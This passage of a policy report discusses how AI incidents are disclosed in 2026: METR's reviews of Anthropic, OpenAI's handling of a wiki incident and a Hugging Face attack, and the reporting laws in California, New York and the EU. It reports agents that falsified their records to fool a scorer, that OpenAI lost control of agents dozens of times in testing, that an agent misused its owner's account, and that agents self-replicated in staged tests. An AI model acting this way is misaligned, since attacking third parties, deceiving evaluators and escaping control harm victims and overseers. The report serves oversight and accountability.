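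Trade secrets already limit voluntary reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report, although it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it could disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

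### The dispute over the wiki

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after outside researchers published their discovery in September. It has not said when it first knew, although visitors from its internet addresses appeared on the German wiki in June. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. The denial, as Nolan reports it, doesn't fully address the allegation, which was about executives. OpenAI also argued that the episode resembled cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour.

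The second argument has some merit, because agents constantly break minor rules and a company that published every case would bury the serious ones. But a company can tell the people affected without making the case public. The wiki's moderator spent weeks deleting what looked like spam, and a short message from OpenAI would have explained where it came from.

After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar also wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before the public disclosure, OpenAI had given European regulators information that it would not give members of Congress.

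### What the law required in late 2026

The clearest reporting duty was in the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. These reports go to officials, so the public may still not learn about the incidents.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model, or tampering with its weights, counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophe also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens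 outside a test designed to provoke it.

Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so the parts of the definition that require an injury don't cover it. The rule on deception comes closest to covering it, because some agents falsified their records. But they were mainly trying to fool an imaginary scorer, and OpenAI could dispute that this made a catastrophe more likely. The wiki incident fits the definition even less well.

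New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that none of the transparency laws passed in the US so far would have covered these events, and he wants legislators to expand the laws.

Another gap, according to 80,000 Hours, is that transparency laws cover a model only once its developer starts selling it. California is a partial exception, because it also requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But these summaries cover only the risks that the developer has chosen to assess, so they are a poor substitute for incident reports.

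The companies' safety policies mainly specify which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed parts of two of them. In September, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment that it finds in training, testing and ordinary use. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so these promises are not entirely voluntary. However, each company writes the definitions in its framework and can still revise the framework.

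Older laws have turned out to apply more widely. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with the rights of the community. Californian local governments have used public nuisance law against makers of lead paint. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

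*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. The warnings in May and June give this argument some support. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety.

A third complaint is that OpenAI withheld information from the investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state had issued subpoenas and allegedly received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Without those details, the figure of 80 is hard to interpret, since "losing control" could mean anything from a minor rule breach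 to an incident as serious as the Hugging Face one.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, and said it had stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. No court has yet tested either side's account. A group of attorneys general from other states has also pressed the company to explain its testing, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

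If the dispute over the subpoenas leads to a court order, Bonta could obtain records that neither Congress nor the outside investigators have seen. But a lawsuit is a slow way to find out what happened, and it gives the company a reason to say as little as possible. Accident investigators avoid some of these problems by keeping their reports separate from claims for damages.

### When nobody is watching

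Hardly any of these rules ensure that victims find out they were attacked. Laws on data breaches generally require the company that held the data to inform its customers, but that company may not know that anyone has broken in, as happened with at least two of the organisations that Claude attacked. The agent's developer may be the only one that knows, and it often has no clear legal duty to warn the victims.

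The reporting laws are also written for large developers. California's applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and most businesses and individuals who run agents don't develop models. If an AI assistant misuses its owner's account, as the gym-booking agent did, the owner may never look at the transcript.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave the largest gap in logging and disclosure. The developer of such a model normally receives no transcripts from the people who run it and cannot switch off their copies. A law can require the developer to report serious incidents, but the developer will learn of them only if somebody reports them. Whoever runs the model decides whether to keep a log and read it. If an agent copied itself to a rented machine, as agents did in the staged replication tests, there might be no operator to question.

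The remaining evidence would then be scattered among several companies. The owner of the rented machine could see a customer's payments and traffic, but would usually have no reason to examine what the customer was running. A website or company that the agent approached might have a record of the visit, but might mistake the agent for an ordinary criminal or a spam program. Rein's estimate of days or weeks was for a single company that could search all of its own logs, bills and accounts.
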